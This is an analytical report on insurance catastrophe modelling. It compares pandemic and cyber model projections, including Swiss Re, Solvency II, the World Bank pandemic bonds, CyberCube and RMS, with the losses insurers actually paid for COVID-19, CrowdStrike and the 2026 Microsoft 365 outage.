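A pandemic model is structured much like a hurricane model, with a virus in place of the storm and people in place of buildings. Swiss Re's event set contains 50,000 simulated pandemics. The modeler decides how often pandemics start, how easily each virus spreads and what share of infected people it kills. The model then reduces infections or deaths to account for medicines and other countermeasures. It breaks down the remaining deaths by age and country and applies them to the people an insurer covers.

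*Life Pandemic Model Updates to U.S. Life Insurance Industry Moderate Scenario* (Rudolph, 2021) describes two US government planning scenarios from 2005. In both, 30% of 300 million Americans catch the virus. The moderate scenario resembles the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. About 0.23% of infected people die, for a total of 209,000 deaths, or 0.7 per 1,000 Americans. The severe scenario resembles the 1918 pandemic and has 1.9 million deaths, or 6.3 per 1,000.

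A 2007 report for the Society of Actuaries, a US professional body, estimated that these deaths would lead to extra life insurance claims of $2.8 billion after tax in the moderate scenario and $64.3 billion in the severe one. The severe scenario has nine times as many deaths but 23 times the claims, partly because the 1918 virus killed many young adults, who tend to have more life insurance than older people. Rudolph shows that applying the 1918 age pattern to the moderate scenario raises claims from $2.8 billion to $5.0 billion with the same number of deaths.

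An insurer can roughly estimate its losses by multiplying the extra death rate by its net amount at risk, which is what it would owe if all its policyholders died, minus the reserves it holds for them. With $100 billion at risk, 1.5 extra deaths per 1,000 would cost it $150 million.

### Why influenza dominated the models

Influenza had caused most of the pandemics for which modelers had usable data. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) lists six influenza pandemics since the 1700s that each killed between 0.3 and 0.8 people per 1,000 worldwide. The 1918 pandemic killed at least 11 per 1,000. The paper cites modelers working for the insurance industry who put the yearly chance of another pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1% and expected influenza to cause most pandemic deaths.

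Some models included coronaviruses before COVID-19. Insurance Journal reported in 2016 that AIR's model already covered them, along with influenza and Ebola. The 2019 version of RMS's model had only two groups, influenza and "emerging infectious diseases". Sawhney writes in *Building a new frontier in pandemic risk modeling post COVID-19* that the second group implicitly included coronaviruses. Unlike the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake, which had been missing from every event set, a coronavirus pandemic was therefore in at least some of them.

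The European Union's capital rules, Solvency II, relied on a narrower model. They require insurers to hold enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss. For life insurers, the standard formula includes a catastrophe in which an extra 1.5 policyholders per 1,000 die within a year. CEIOPS (2009), the committee of European insurance supervisors, took this number from a 2007 Swiss Re study, where it was the top of a range of 1.0 to 1.5.

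CEIOPS noted at the time that the study left out pandemics of other diseases, such as SARS, and might not allow enough for influenza jumping from birds to humans. It thought fixing these gaps would probably raise the estimate, and it also thought the 1918 pandemic had killed more than 5 per 1,000 people. CEIOPS still kept the figure of 1.5 per 1,000, partly because it had made the rule stricter by not letting insurers offset the claims with savings on annuities when pensioners die early.

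Swiss Re later published results for individual countries. In its model, a 1-in-200-year pandemic causes about 1.2 extra deaths per 1,000 people in the UK and 1.82 in China.

### How deadly was COVID-19 on the same scale?

Swiss Re (2021) reports that deaths in the US and the UK were 20% to 25% above normal in the first year of the pandemic. The normal US death rate is 8.64 per 1,000, so the excess was about 1.7 to 2.2 per 1,000. The UK's normal rate is about 9 per 1,000, so its excess was about 1.8 to 2.3. Excess deaths in 2020 were low or negative in Australia and New Zealand, which closed their borders early.

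The British figure is well above Swiss Re's 1.2, but Swiss Re modelled people with life insurance, who are usually younger, richer and healthier than average. In 2020 the company warned against comparing its results with national statistics. In the second quarter of that year, deaths among Americans with individual life insurance rose by 10% to 13%, compared with 18% to 23% in the whole population.

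Rudolph estimates that insured Americans normally die at 57% of the population's rate, or about 4.9 per 1,000. An increase of 10% to 13% in that rate adds 0.5 to 0.6 deaths per 1,000. If the same ratios held in the UK, there were about 0.6 to 0.7 excess deaths per 1,000 insured people there.

| Benchmark or outcome | Population | Extra deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| US moderate scenario | General | 0.7 |
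| Swiss Re, 1-in-200-year pandemic, UK | Insured | 1.2 |
| Solvency II shock | Insured | 1.5 |
| US severe scenario | General | 6.3 |
| COVID-19, first year, US | General | 1.7–2.2 |
| COVID-19, first year, UK | General | 1.8–2.3 |
| COVID-19, 2020, Australia and New Zealand | General | About zero or below |
| COVID-19, first year, US (estimate) | Insured | 0.5–0.6 |
| COVID-19, first year, UK (estimate) | Insured | 0.6–0.7 |

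Swiss Re has not published its whole loss curve, but a simple assumption gives a rough idea of the return period. Chen (2025), in *An Enhanced Internal Model for Pandemic Risk*, a thesis written at the insurer AXA, assumes that a pandemic starts in 4% of years. If the chance of a higher death toll then falls exponentially, reaching 0.5% at 1.2 deaths per 1,000, the yearly chance of at least s extra deaths per 1,000 is

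0.04 × 8^(−s/1.2).

At 0.6 to 0.7 extra deaths, the return period is about 70 to 85 years. Mistakenly using the British general population would give about 570 to 1,200 years and make the model look far worse than it was.

These return periods cover only the first year of COVID-19, whereas Swiss Re's figure of 1.2 per 1,000 covers a whole pandemic. If the second year was as bad as the first for insured people, the total was about 1.2 to 1.4 per 1,000, close to or slightly above the 1-in-200-year level. The exponential curve is also a guess. Fan and colleagues found that the distribution of influenza deaths has a much fatter tail, which would make moderate death tolls rarer and extreme ones more common than the formula implies.

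Early in the pandemic, a reinsurance underwriter at Gen Re wrote that an event of this scope might happen once every 20 to 50 years. That is much more often than once in 200 years, but the estimate covers the whole event, including the economic disruption, and was not based on insured deaths. Swiss Re notes that US mortality had not risen by 10% in a single year since 1918, and British mortality had not done so since 1951.

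Lockdowns make the mortality models hard to judge. They presumably saved many lives, and modelers had mostly not allowed for closures on that scale. A model without lockdowns that still gave roughly the right number of deaths may have been based on too mild a virus.

### What life insurers paid

Early in the pandemic, most of the dead were old people without much life insurance. LIMRA, a US life insurance trade association, found that deaths among insured Americans were 12% above average when the pandemic first hit in 2020. Its chief actuary said that this was "not huge because we have reserves", according to Inquirer's *Life insurers adapt pandemic risk models after claims jump* (2022). Worldwide, insurers reported $3.5 billion of life claims from COVID-19 in 2020.

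Insurers expected vaccines to reduce COVID-19 claims in 2021, but they reported $5.5 billion in claims in the first nine months. The Delta variant spread faster, and more of the people who died were of working age or unvaccinated. The Dutch insurer Aegon paid $111 million in the Americas in the third quarter, up from $31 million a year earlier. Munich Re raised its estimate of life and health claims for the year from €400 million to €600 million. Dyson (2022) reported that it still expected €300 million in claims for 2022.

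Even in the first year, deaths rose among working-age people as well as the old. In England, deaths among men aged 45 to 64 were 31% above normal, compared with 23% for men aged 85 or over. Most of the extra deaths were among the old because their normal death rate is so much higher, but a similar percentage increase at working ages matters more to an insurer.

Claims also depend on which working-age people die. In 2021 Swiss Re cut its expected loss per 100,000 American deaths from $200 million to $150 million because the people then dying were "less insured", as S&P Global (2021) reported.

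Rudolph estimated in September 2020 that 0.87 deaths per 1,000 with COVID-19's age pattern would cost US life insurers $3.5 billion after tax. Scaling this to the first year's actual excess mortality gives about $7 billion to $9 billion. The reported claims of $9.0 billion worldwide over a longer period look low by comparison, although some insurers may not have reported COVID-19 claims separately. Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time* quotes an AIR estimate that life insurers could lose $50 billion in a pandemic like that of 1918, more than five times the reported claims.

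### Early estimates of non-life losses

The first estimates for other kinds of insurance were high and very uncertain. Two from spring 2020 appear in slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society. NCCI, which collects US workers' compensation data, estimated that losses in this line alone could be $3 billion to $82 billion, depending mainly on infection rates and how many claims would qualify. The broker Willis Towers Watson put losses in the main non-life lines in the US and the UK at $10 billion to $80 billion. Others warned of a total above $100 billion.

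Later totals added up the losses companies reported. Guy Carpenter's *Top 10 largest insured losses versus projections for COVID-19* (March 2021) put reported losses near $30 billion, about half the midpoint of public estimates. A running total in Reinsurance News' *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports* had reached $37.4 billion by June 2021. *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden* (Gallin, 2022) gives the broker Howden's total of about $44 billion through September 2021.

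| Date | Total ($ billion) | Losses included |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | 3–82 | Estimate for workers' compensation in 38 US states |
| May 2020 | 10–80 | Estimate for main non-life lines, US and UK |
| Early in the pandemic | More than 100 | Market warnings |
| March 2021 | Nearly 30 | Reported by companies |
| June 2021 | 37.4 | Reported by companies |
| September 2021 | About 44 | All lines, from Howden |

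The total was less than half the $100 billion in the early warnings. It fell within Willis Towers Watson's range, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the top of that range was eight times the bottom.

In 2020 insurers lost more than $35 billion to COVID-19, about 90% of it in non-life lines, mostly from event cancellation and business interruption. In the first nine months of 2021, life claims were $5.5 billion and non-life claims were only $1.2 billion. Insurers had excluded communicable diseases from many new policies, and the older policies had limits. Howden's head of analytics said $40 billion was "pretty much exhausting what was underwritten".

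COVID-19 losses varied widely among insurers. Milliman's *Themes emerging from Q1 2020 earnings releases for nonlife insurance companies* lists what insurers set aside in the first quarter of 2020. Markel's provision of $325 million was 24% of its premiums for the quarter, while Chubb's $13 million was 0.2%, so an industry average would have been a poor guide to either company's risk.

The COVID-19 losses of the four largest European reinsurers fell from $10.4 billion in 2020 to $4.1 billion in 2021 and $1.6 billion in 2022, according to Atlas Magazine's totals.

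Credit insurance did better than many people expected. *The COVID Year* (Casualty Actuarial Society, 2021) reports that trade credit insurers, which pay suppliers when their customers don't, had few of the large claims that a deep recession should have produced, because European governments offered backstops. The premiums for these backstops raised insurers' loss ratios by about 30 percentage points. US mortgage insurers also expected little damage, since house prices rose and lenders let borrowers postpone payments.

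### Why the early losses were not life losses

In November 2020 Denis Kessler, who chaired the reinsurer SCOR, said the biggest surprise of the crisis was that non-life losses dominated. In Intelligent Insurer's *Why the re/insurance industry failed to anticipate COVID-19's P&C impact* (2020), he explained that most models estimated the number of victims and simplified everything else. Usually only companies with a large life business monitored their pandemic risk closely.

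Governments then closed businesses to save lives. In Kessler's words, "Political decisions have substituted life exposures with P&C [property and casualty] exposures." A modeler would have had to predict when governments would close businesses, for how long, and how much financial help they would offer. Kessler thought such decisions were extremely difficult to model.

Gen Re's underwriter was more critical of the industry. Quarantines are centuries old, and schools and restaurants had closed in earlier pandemics. Insurers had considered that the authorities might shut a workplace after an employee fell ill, but had thought too little about closures of workplaces where nobody was sick. An epidemiologist the underwriter consulted during the pandemic found the reaction entirely predictable.

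Fan and colleagues cite a World Bank estimate, published before COVID-19, that a pandemic as severe as that of 1918 might reduce global output by about 5%, and that people's efforts to avoid infection would cause about 60% of the reduction. Insurers could have known that a pandemic would close many businesses, but they had not connected this to the policies that might pay for the closures.

The Solvency II formula had the same gap. Its pandemic shock applies to life insurance, and the non-life part contains no reference to pandemics. Gen Re's underwriter estimated that German life insurers held about €2 billion of capital against the pandemic shock, while the expected economic loss in Germany was about €250 billion. Most of that loss was uninsured, but if private insurance had covered even 1% of it, the claims would have exceeded that capital.

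Richter and Wilson (2020) give insurers more credit in *Covid-19*, which compares the first months of the pandemic with a scenario that a well-run insurer might have used beforehand, based on SARS and the 1918 influenza. Such a scenario correctly predicted that investment losses would exceed insurance claims and that life claims would be fairly small. It was wrong about cancelled events and business interruption, where policyholders challenged wordings and exclusions that insurers had thought were clear, and courts had to decide what the policies covered.

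Insurance may have changed how people behaved during the pandemic. Richter and Wilson suggest that it may explain why Wimbledon, which had bought pandemic cover for years, canceled its 2020 tennis tournament, while the French Open, which had no such cover, postponed its own. They also worry that governments would be more willing to order closures, or to press insurers to pay for excluded losses, if they knew that insurers could bear the cost. Hurricane models have no equivalent problem, because insurance does not affect a storm's path.

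### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

COVID-19 also tested a contract whose modeled probabilities are public. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds and related contracts called swaps to fund its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was meant to send money quickly to poor countries during an outbreak. Donor governments funded the interest paid to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. According to the World Bank (2017), AIR was the only modeler. AIR also later decided whether the outbreak had met the conditions.

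The total cover was $425 million, in two classes. Class A covered influenza and coronaviruses, while the riskier Class B covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases. Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* gives the modeled figures:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | $275 million | $150 million |
| Modeled chance of a payout | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss, as a share of cover | 3.57% | 7.74% |
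| Interest margin on the bonds | 6.9% | 11.5% |

These are almost certainly yearly figures. They imply an average payout of $21.4 million a year, close to the $20 million that the group Global Health Advocates calculated. Over the three-year term, the modeled chance of a payout was therefore about 14% for Class A and 26% for Class B. A payout from Class B was not very surprising, and one payout is very little evidence about whether 9.44% was right. *Consider inequality*, written before the bonds paid, notes that only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the conditions. At Class B's modeled rate, the chance of at least two in 14 years is about 40%, but AIR could consider the earlier outbreaks when it set the rate.

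The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for COVID-19. At least 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak. There had to be at least 250 cases and 250 deaths, with at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of cases, and the number of cases in developing countries had to be growing exponentially.

The requirement for deaths in more than one country had already prevented a payout for Ebola. The outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 had killed about 1,700 people by July 2019, but too few died in neighboring Uganda. The facility's cash fund, which did not depend on the bonds, paid $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one.

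For COVID-19, the growth condition caused the final delay. On April 9, 2020, AIR reported that cases in the relevant countries were not yet growing fast enough, partly because the outbreak in China had slowed. A week later it found that growth had met the condition from March 31. On April 27, 17 weeks after China had reported the outbreak, the World Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries. This was the maximum for a coronavirus, because Class A would pay only a sixth of its value for that type of virus. All the money had arrived by the end of September.

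Investors had expected the loss. Artemis reports that by March 2, eight weeks before the World Bank allocated the money, some dealers were seeking bids as low as 5 cents on the dollar for the Class B bonds. In mid-April, before news of the payout, the bonds still traded at slightly above 10% of face value, according to Insurance Journal.

Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The devil's in the detail*, collect the main criticisms of the facility. Lawrence Summers, a former World Bank chief economist who co-wrote *Pandemic risk*, called it "an embarrassing mistake". Olga Jonas, another former World Bank economist, objected that it "waits for people to die". During the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak, the monthly cost of an effective response rose about a hundredfold in roughly the time the bonds would take to pay out.

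The World Bank replies that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases worldwide when the conditions were met. The money was therefore early relative to those countries' case counts, but late for a facility meant to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics.

Critics also said the bonds were too expensive. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, about 1.7 times the modeled payout over three years, but received $195.84 million. Neither that payout nor the lack of one before 2020 shows whether the price was fair. The World Bank did not renew the cover when it expired in July 2020.

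The dispute was mainly about the gap between what the contract measured and what the countries needed, which an accurate model could not have closed. It had little to do with the modeled risk, because AIR's model included coronaviruses and assigned a substantial probability to a payout.

### Rebuilding the models

RMS, now part of Moody's, has since given coronaviruses their own category. Sawhney describes a new version in which governments tighten restrictions as hospitals fill up, and vaccines arrive after a delay that varies by country. In the model, school closures affect children's contacts more than adults', while a full lockdown affects all ages. Immunity also fades, so a simulated pandemic can return in several waves and produce losses over several years. The older version did not include repeated waves, which matters because insurers paid more life claims in 2021 than in 2020.

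These changes make the simulated pandemics more realistic for life insurers. Sawhney does not discuss using the simulated lockdowns to estimate business interruption or event cancellation claims, although most of the losses in 2020 came from those lines.

Chen's model for AXA adds vaccines and four phases of quarantine, and simulates three years day by day. It draws on six past pandemics, whereas Swiss Re's model used three. For a 1-in-200-year event, it gives an average of 2.53 extra deaths per 1,000 people across the countries and regions where AXA operates, about 70% above the Solvency II figure. This average gives small and large countries equal weight, and Chen notes that the people AXA insures may differ in age from the general population.

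The higher figure still depends on very few events. If pandemics start in 4% of years, only one in eight would cause a 1-in-200-year loss or worse. Six past pandemics would, on average, include fewer than one that bad. Chen's fitted distribution has such a heavy tail that its variance is infinite, so a small change in the data could change the result a lot.

Chen checked the model against past pandemics and the Solvency II formula. But Chen had already used COVID-19 data to set the effects of quarantine and the differences in death rates between countries, so a good match with COVID-19 would not be independent evidence that the model is accurate.

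No pandemic of similar size has followed COVID-19 to provide such evidence. At a rate of 4% a year, there was an 88% chance of no new pandemic from 2023 through 2025, so the absence of one is little evidence about the rate. In January 2022, a modeler at RMS thought another coronavirus outbreak was likely within ten years, though it would not necessarily become a pandemic.

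## What did cyber models predict, and what have cyber events cost insurers?

A large cyber event usually spreads through technology that many companies share. RMS (2020) points out that an insurer can cover buildings in both Japan and California and be confident that no single earthquake will damage both. A single cyber event, however, can affect customers in both places if they run the same software. Cyber modelers therefore concentrate on failures that could produce thousands of claims at once. No event so far has cost insurers nearly as much as the worst ones in the models, so most of the evidence comes from much smaller losses.

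### How a model builds a cyber event

Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) describes one commercial model. CyberCube is a modeling firm that began inside the security company Symantec in 2015. Its modelers look for "single points of failure", meaning suppliers or products whose failure would hurt many companies at once, such as a cloud provider, an operating system or an email service. They use data on millions of companies to estimate which companies depend on each supplier, how attractive each company is to attackers and how well it defends itself.

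A scenario then specifies what goes wrong. In one of the study's 23 scenarios, a disgruntled employee of a cloud provider releases malware that shuts down the service for days or weeks. The model estimates how many customers lose the service, how long they take to recover and what this costs them. Business interruption makes up 92% of the insured loss in this scenario. If attackers instead steal data from an email provider, investigation and response make up 65% of the insured loss, legal liability 25% and business interruption only 9%.

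Finally, the model applies the policy terms. Besides the usual limits and deductibles, cyber policies have a waiting period, typically 4 to 12 hours, before business interruption cover begins. Suppose malware shuts down 500 of an insurer's customers for 72 hours, and each loses $100,000 of income a day. With a 12-hour waiting period, the insurer owes $250,000 per customer, or $125 million in all. An 18-hour outage is a quarter as long but would cost the insurer a tenth as much, and an 11-hour outage would cost it nothing.

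*Economy shows resilience to recent cyber attacks*, an article by CyberCube executives Laux and Bole, estimates that the strictest exclusion clauses for widespread events would reduce the 1-in-100-year US loss by 55% to 65%.

The insurer Beazley, the reinsurer Munich Re and the broker Gallagher Re together built a much simpler model, which Georgiou (2024) presents in *Cyber Realistic Disaster Scenario Development and Modelling*. They applied three malware scenarios to 20,000 synthetic policyholders that represent a global market with $13 billion of premiums. The model adds up income lost by companies that the malware shuts down, recovery costs at companies where the attack only partly succeeds, and losses at companies that depend on a victim.

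The worst of these scenarios would cost insurers more than twice their annual premiums. The three firms chose inputs close to the limit of what they thought technically possible. They didn't assign probabilities to the scenarios because they saw no objective way to derive them from current data. Vendors of probabilistic models have to estimate a frequency for every event from the same short history.

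### Different answers for the same portfolio

In 2019 several vendors compared their cyber models for the first time. RMS, which took part, reports that they all modeled the same 46 US companies. Some of the disagreement between the teams was about the companies' revenue rather than cyberattacks. For one company, their estimates of annual revenue included both $750 million and $75 billion.

Guy Carpenter later compared results for the whole global market from the vendors CyberCube, Guidewire Cyence and RMS. Carrier Management reported the 2023 figures, and Insurance Business' *Cyber insurance market expands as global risk dynamics shift* gives the range for 2024.

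| Year | Portfolio | Return period | Lowest and highest loss | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 46 US companies | 100 years | — | 4.1 |
| 2019 | 46 US companies | 10,000 years | — | 6.7 |
| 2023 | Global market | 50 years | $5.5 billion and $24.4 billion | 4.4 |
| 2023 | Global market | 200 years | $15.6 billion and $33.4 billion | 2.1 |
| 2024 | Global market | 200 years | $20 billion and $46 billion | 2.3 |

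(RMS published only the ratios for 2019, and they leave out one model with very different results.)

According to ProgramBusiness' *Cyber Models Put 1:200-Year Loss Event at Up to $33.4B*, CyberCube's loss estimates tended to be the highest in 2023 and RMS's the lowest. If so, CyberCube expected a $20 billion loss more often than once in 50 years, and RMS less often than once in 200. An insurer would learn little about which rate is right from ten years without such a loss, which would favor 1 in 200 over 1 in 50 by only about 1.2 to 1.

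RMS suspected that the lowest results in the 2019 exercise came from a model that extrapolated from past incidents. It argued that an analyst who extrapolated from past cloud failures would conclude that an extreme outage is impossible. The objection is fair, but without extrapolation modelers have little except judgment to estimate the largest losses.

In July 2023 Carrier Management quoted Guy Carpenter as saying that the models' results were "gradually converging". By March 2024 the broker had run the same 50,000 policies as the year before through new versions of the three models, and its *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) concluded that the losses were not necessarily converging. Cyence had removed some of its most severe events because it doubted they were plausible. CyberCube had raised its largest losses because it now expected those events to hit more companies. No event between the two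 versions had caused losses close to that size, so the vendors had no such claims to guide their changes.

A company's revenue explained more of the difference between the models than any other input. The models differed most on small companies, where data are poor and each vendor fills the gaps in its own way. A year later, Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) found that vendors still disagreed about the extent to which cyber events lead to losses.

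### The projections of 2019

In their 2019 study, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube put the 1-in-100-year insured loss from US cyber catastrophes at $14.6 billion and the 1-in-200-year loss at $16.1 billion. Both are totals for a year and may include several events. They cover only standalone US cyber policies, so they leave out silent cover, cyber cover added to other policies, and other countries. The study used a synthetic portfolio representing a market with $2.6 billion of premiums. The costliest scenario was a loss of data through an unknown flaw in a leading operating system, which would cost $23.8 billion and happen less than once in 300 years.

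Insurers have not had a year close to that since. This was likely even if the model was right, because the chance of six years without a 1-in-100-year loss is 94%.

Projected cyber losses became smaller relative to premiums after 2019. That year, the projected 1-in-200-year loss was 6.2 times annual premiums. By 2023, annual premiums had grown to $9 billion in the US, with another $5 billion elsewhere, according to Global Reinsurance. The three vendors' projected 1-in-200-year losses were then only 1.1 to 2.4 times global premiums. At the 2019 multiple, the US loss alone would have been about $56 billion, more than any of the three models projected for the whole world in 2024.

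Part of the change came from insurers charging more premium for the same risk. They also added exclusions, and the vendors revised their models. The published figures don't separate these causes, so they can't show that the 2019 projection was too high. But an insurer that kept using the old multiple would have held over two and a half times as much capital per dollar of premium as the highest 2023 model required.

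Lloyd's also published a cyber scenario in 2019, the "Bashe attack", in which contagious malware infects companies around the world. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube cite its estimate that 86% of the economic loss, or $166 billion, would be uninsured, implying a total loss of about $193 billion, of which insurers would pay $27 billion. NotPetya, the most destructive real malware attack, caused about a twentieth of that total loss. No attack like the one in the scenario has happened since 2019, but as with other deterministic scenarios, that is not evidence for or against the estimate.

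### What the largest events cost

Figures for past events are rough, and several are early estimates.

| Event | What happened | Economic loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Ransomware that spread by itself | $4 billion | $60 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Destructive malware, spread partly through Ukrainian accounting software | Up to $10 billion | More than $3 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Attack through file-transfer software | — | Expected to exceed $250 million |
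| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Attack on a US health payment processor | — | Expected to exceed $250 million |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Faulty update to security software | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies | Most estimates between $300 million and $1.5 billion |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Email outage after a technical fault | — | Estimates from under $100 million to $700 million |

Laux and Bole give $10 billion as the "insurance impact" of the NotPetya attack, but the 2019 study that CyberCube co-wrote gives that amount as the economic loss. The study cites an insured loss of more than $3 billion from Property Claim Services (PCS) and forecasts that most of it would fall on policies that did not mention cyberattacks.

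Geneva Association (2026), a report from an insurance industry research body, compares nine cyber events from WannaCry to CrowdStrike. They include the 2020 SolarWinds compromise, the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange and the software firm Kaseya, and the 2021 Log4j software flaw. All nine fit on a scale that ends at $10 billion. Some caused less than $250 million in insured losses, the level at which PCS declares a cyber catastrophe.

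The main shared cyber events of 2025 do not appear to have caused insurers a catastrophic loss. Ransomware disabled the MUSE check-in software that Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports used, but Dyson reports that it was unclear whether the airports had cyber insurance or whether it would pay. Attackers also exploited Microsoft's SharePoint service, and the three largest cloud providers each had a significant outage. Insurers nevertheless kept cutting their prices, which they would hardly have done after a catastrophic loss.

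### CrowdStrike: an ordinary loss from a missing event

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed millions of Windows computers. Airlines canceled or delayed more than 7,000 flights. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* cites an estimate from the insurance firm Parametrix that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. Health care lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by finance at $1.15 billion and air travel at $860 million. Delta Air Lines put its cost at $500 million (Gorelick, 2024).

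Analysts published estimates of the insured loss within weeks. The table draws on Guy Carpenter's *A Closer Look* (2024) and Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*.

| Estimate by | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | More than $250 million | All insurance, including silent cover |
| Coalition, an insurer | $270 million to $960 million | US cyber insurance |
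| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Global cyber insurance |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Global standalone cyber insurance |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic loss, not insured loss |

A settled total for the CrowdStrike outage is hard to find, but the evidence suggests that the final loss was toward the low end of estimates. Beazley's chief executive, Adrian Cox, at one point expected an industry loss in the low single-digit billions, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*. But Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024) reports that Beazley received only a small fraction of the notices that followed less well-known supplier failures.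 Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* reports that industry sources described the financial impact as negligible. Even a $300 million loss would have been only about 2% of global cyber premiums.

CyberCube said that its estimate corresponded to a return period of two to six years in its model. It also said that CrowdStrike could be the largest insured loss in the 20-year history of affirmative cyber insurance. The growth of the market explains much of the apparent conflict between these statements. A loss with that return period would be expected three to ten times in 20 years, but insurers had far fewer policies in most of those years, so the same failure would have cost them much less.

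As a share of premiums, CyberCube's figures are consistent with its own record of past events. Its range for CrowdStrike was 3% to 10% of premiums, so the model implies a loss of at least 3% about every two years and of at least 10% about every six. In the six years that Laux and Bole reviewed, seven events cost insurers at least 1% of premiums, and one of those, NotPetya, cost at least 10%. This is encouraging for small losses, but CyberCube did this research while preparing a new version of the model, so it is not an independent test.

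So the model's frequency for losses of this size may have been about right. But Guy Carpenter (2024) found that none of the leading vendors had comprehensively modeled the event. Their models included no accidental failure tied directly to CrowdStrike, and the vendors had too little information about how suppliers depend on other suppliers. Some vendors modeled only malicious attacks.

A loss can have an ordinary return period even if the model omits that type of event, because an exceedance curve combines all the model's events, whatever their cause. Suppose a model contains only attacks, which cause losses of $1 billion or more once every four years. A faulty update that costs $1 billion then looks like a 1-in-4-year loss. If faulty updates cause losses that large once every ten years, the true rate of such losses is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 a year, or about once every three years. An insurer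 cannot tell from one loss which rate is correct.

The missing event also matters because it affects different policyholders. *Navigating the recent CrowdStrike update crisis* (Mago, 2024), written for Moody's on the day of the outage, likens it to a supply chain attack, in which criminals plant malicious code in a supplier's software. The software spreads in the same way, but the costs differ. After the CrowdStrike outage, few companies had to investigate an intrusion, notify customers of stolen data or pay a ransom, so almost all of the insured loss was business interruption. An insurer that covered accidental failures for airlines could lose far more than its market share suggests, while one that covered only attacks could lose nothing.

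Guy Carpenter therefore had to adapt the vendors' scenarios to make its estimate. Its analysts selected events with similar spread and outage times, adjusted them for the share of companies using Falcon on the affected versions of Windows, and counted only the cost of business interruption at the companies themselves or through their suppliers. Soon after the outage, some vendors issued their own estimates, called "event tracks". These can help an insurer plan for claims but, like estimates made after a hurricane, they do not test what the models projected beforehand.

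The loss was small partly because the failure was short. CyberCube reports that CrowdStrike withdrew the update after about 90 minutes, and that companies had restored 90% of systems 19 hours later. Many companies recovered before their waiting periods ended. By Guy Carpenter's estimate, the outage also affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance.

### A day without email

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 lasted much longer than most waiting periods but appears to have cost insurers little. *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* (Hinton, 2026) reports that it began on November 12 and, by Microsoft's preliminary account, affected customers for 23 hours and 50 minutes. A defect in a fix for Microsoft's network gateway servers caused the outage, and at the worst point more than 80% of those servers stopped responding. CyberCube counts about 18 hours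 of severe disruption and 38 hours in total.

Within four days of the Microsoft outage, published estimates of the insured loss differed about sevenfold (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). CyberCube thought the loss would most likely be below $100 million and put a conservative upper limit at $350 million. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated $300 million to $500 million, and the broker Acrisure estimated $700 million. They were all estimating the cost of the same event, so different assumptions about how often such events happen don't explain the gap.

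Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* gives CyberCube's reasons for its low estimate. Only some policies cover an accidental failure at an outside supplier, customers could switch to other ways of communicating, and most companies can still make sales without email. The outage may have wasted a lot of working time, but business interruption policies pay for lost income. The estimate came from CyberCube's own catastrophe model, so it does not yet confirm that the model is accurate, and comparing it with actual claims will be a better test.

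The 2019 study had estimated that a long cloud outage would cause $14.3 billion in insured losses for US standalone policies alone. The Microsoft outage does not refute that estimate, because the study's scenario involved malware and could last for weeks. But it shows that a supplier with a huge number of customers may still be unable to cause a huge insured loss. Modelers also need to know what each customer uses the service for, which is much harder to observe from outside.

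### The ransomware surge

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, was insurers' most costly cyber problem between 2019 and 2021. Criminals mostly attacked companies one at a time, so the losses came from many ordinary claims rather than a catastrophe. These claims increased attritional losses, and insurers raised their prices. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Market Continues to Expand as Rates Adjust, Says Guy Carpenter* (2025) describes significant price increases in 2021 and 2022, before prices stabilized in 2023. Guy Carpenter has referred to triple-digit increases, meaning that some prices at least doubled.

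The 2019 study rated a large ransomware attack on a cloud provider as the second most likely catastrophe. It was right that ransomware would matter, but the losses came mainly from separate attacks, which insurers account for in their ordinary pricing rather than in a catastrophe model. Vendors have since given ransomware more weight in their models. Criminals' skill and motivation are relevant to both separate attacks and catastrophes, but the frequency of separate attacks is not direct evidence of how often a single attack will hit thousands of companies.

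*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the US cyber loss ratio, which is claims as a percentage of premiums, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, the highest since the ransomware surge. On premiums of $9.46 billion, 53% is about $5 billion of claims in one year. The increase of 4.3 points equals about $400 million of claims, as much as CyberCube's low estimate of worldwide insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage.

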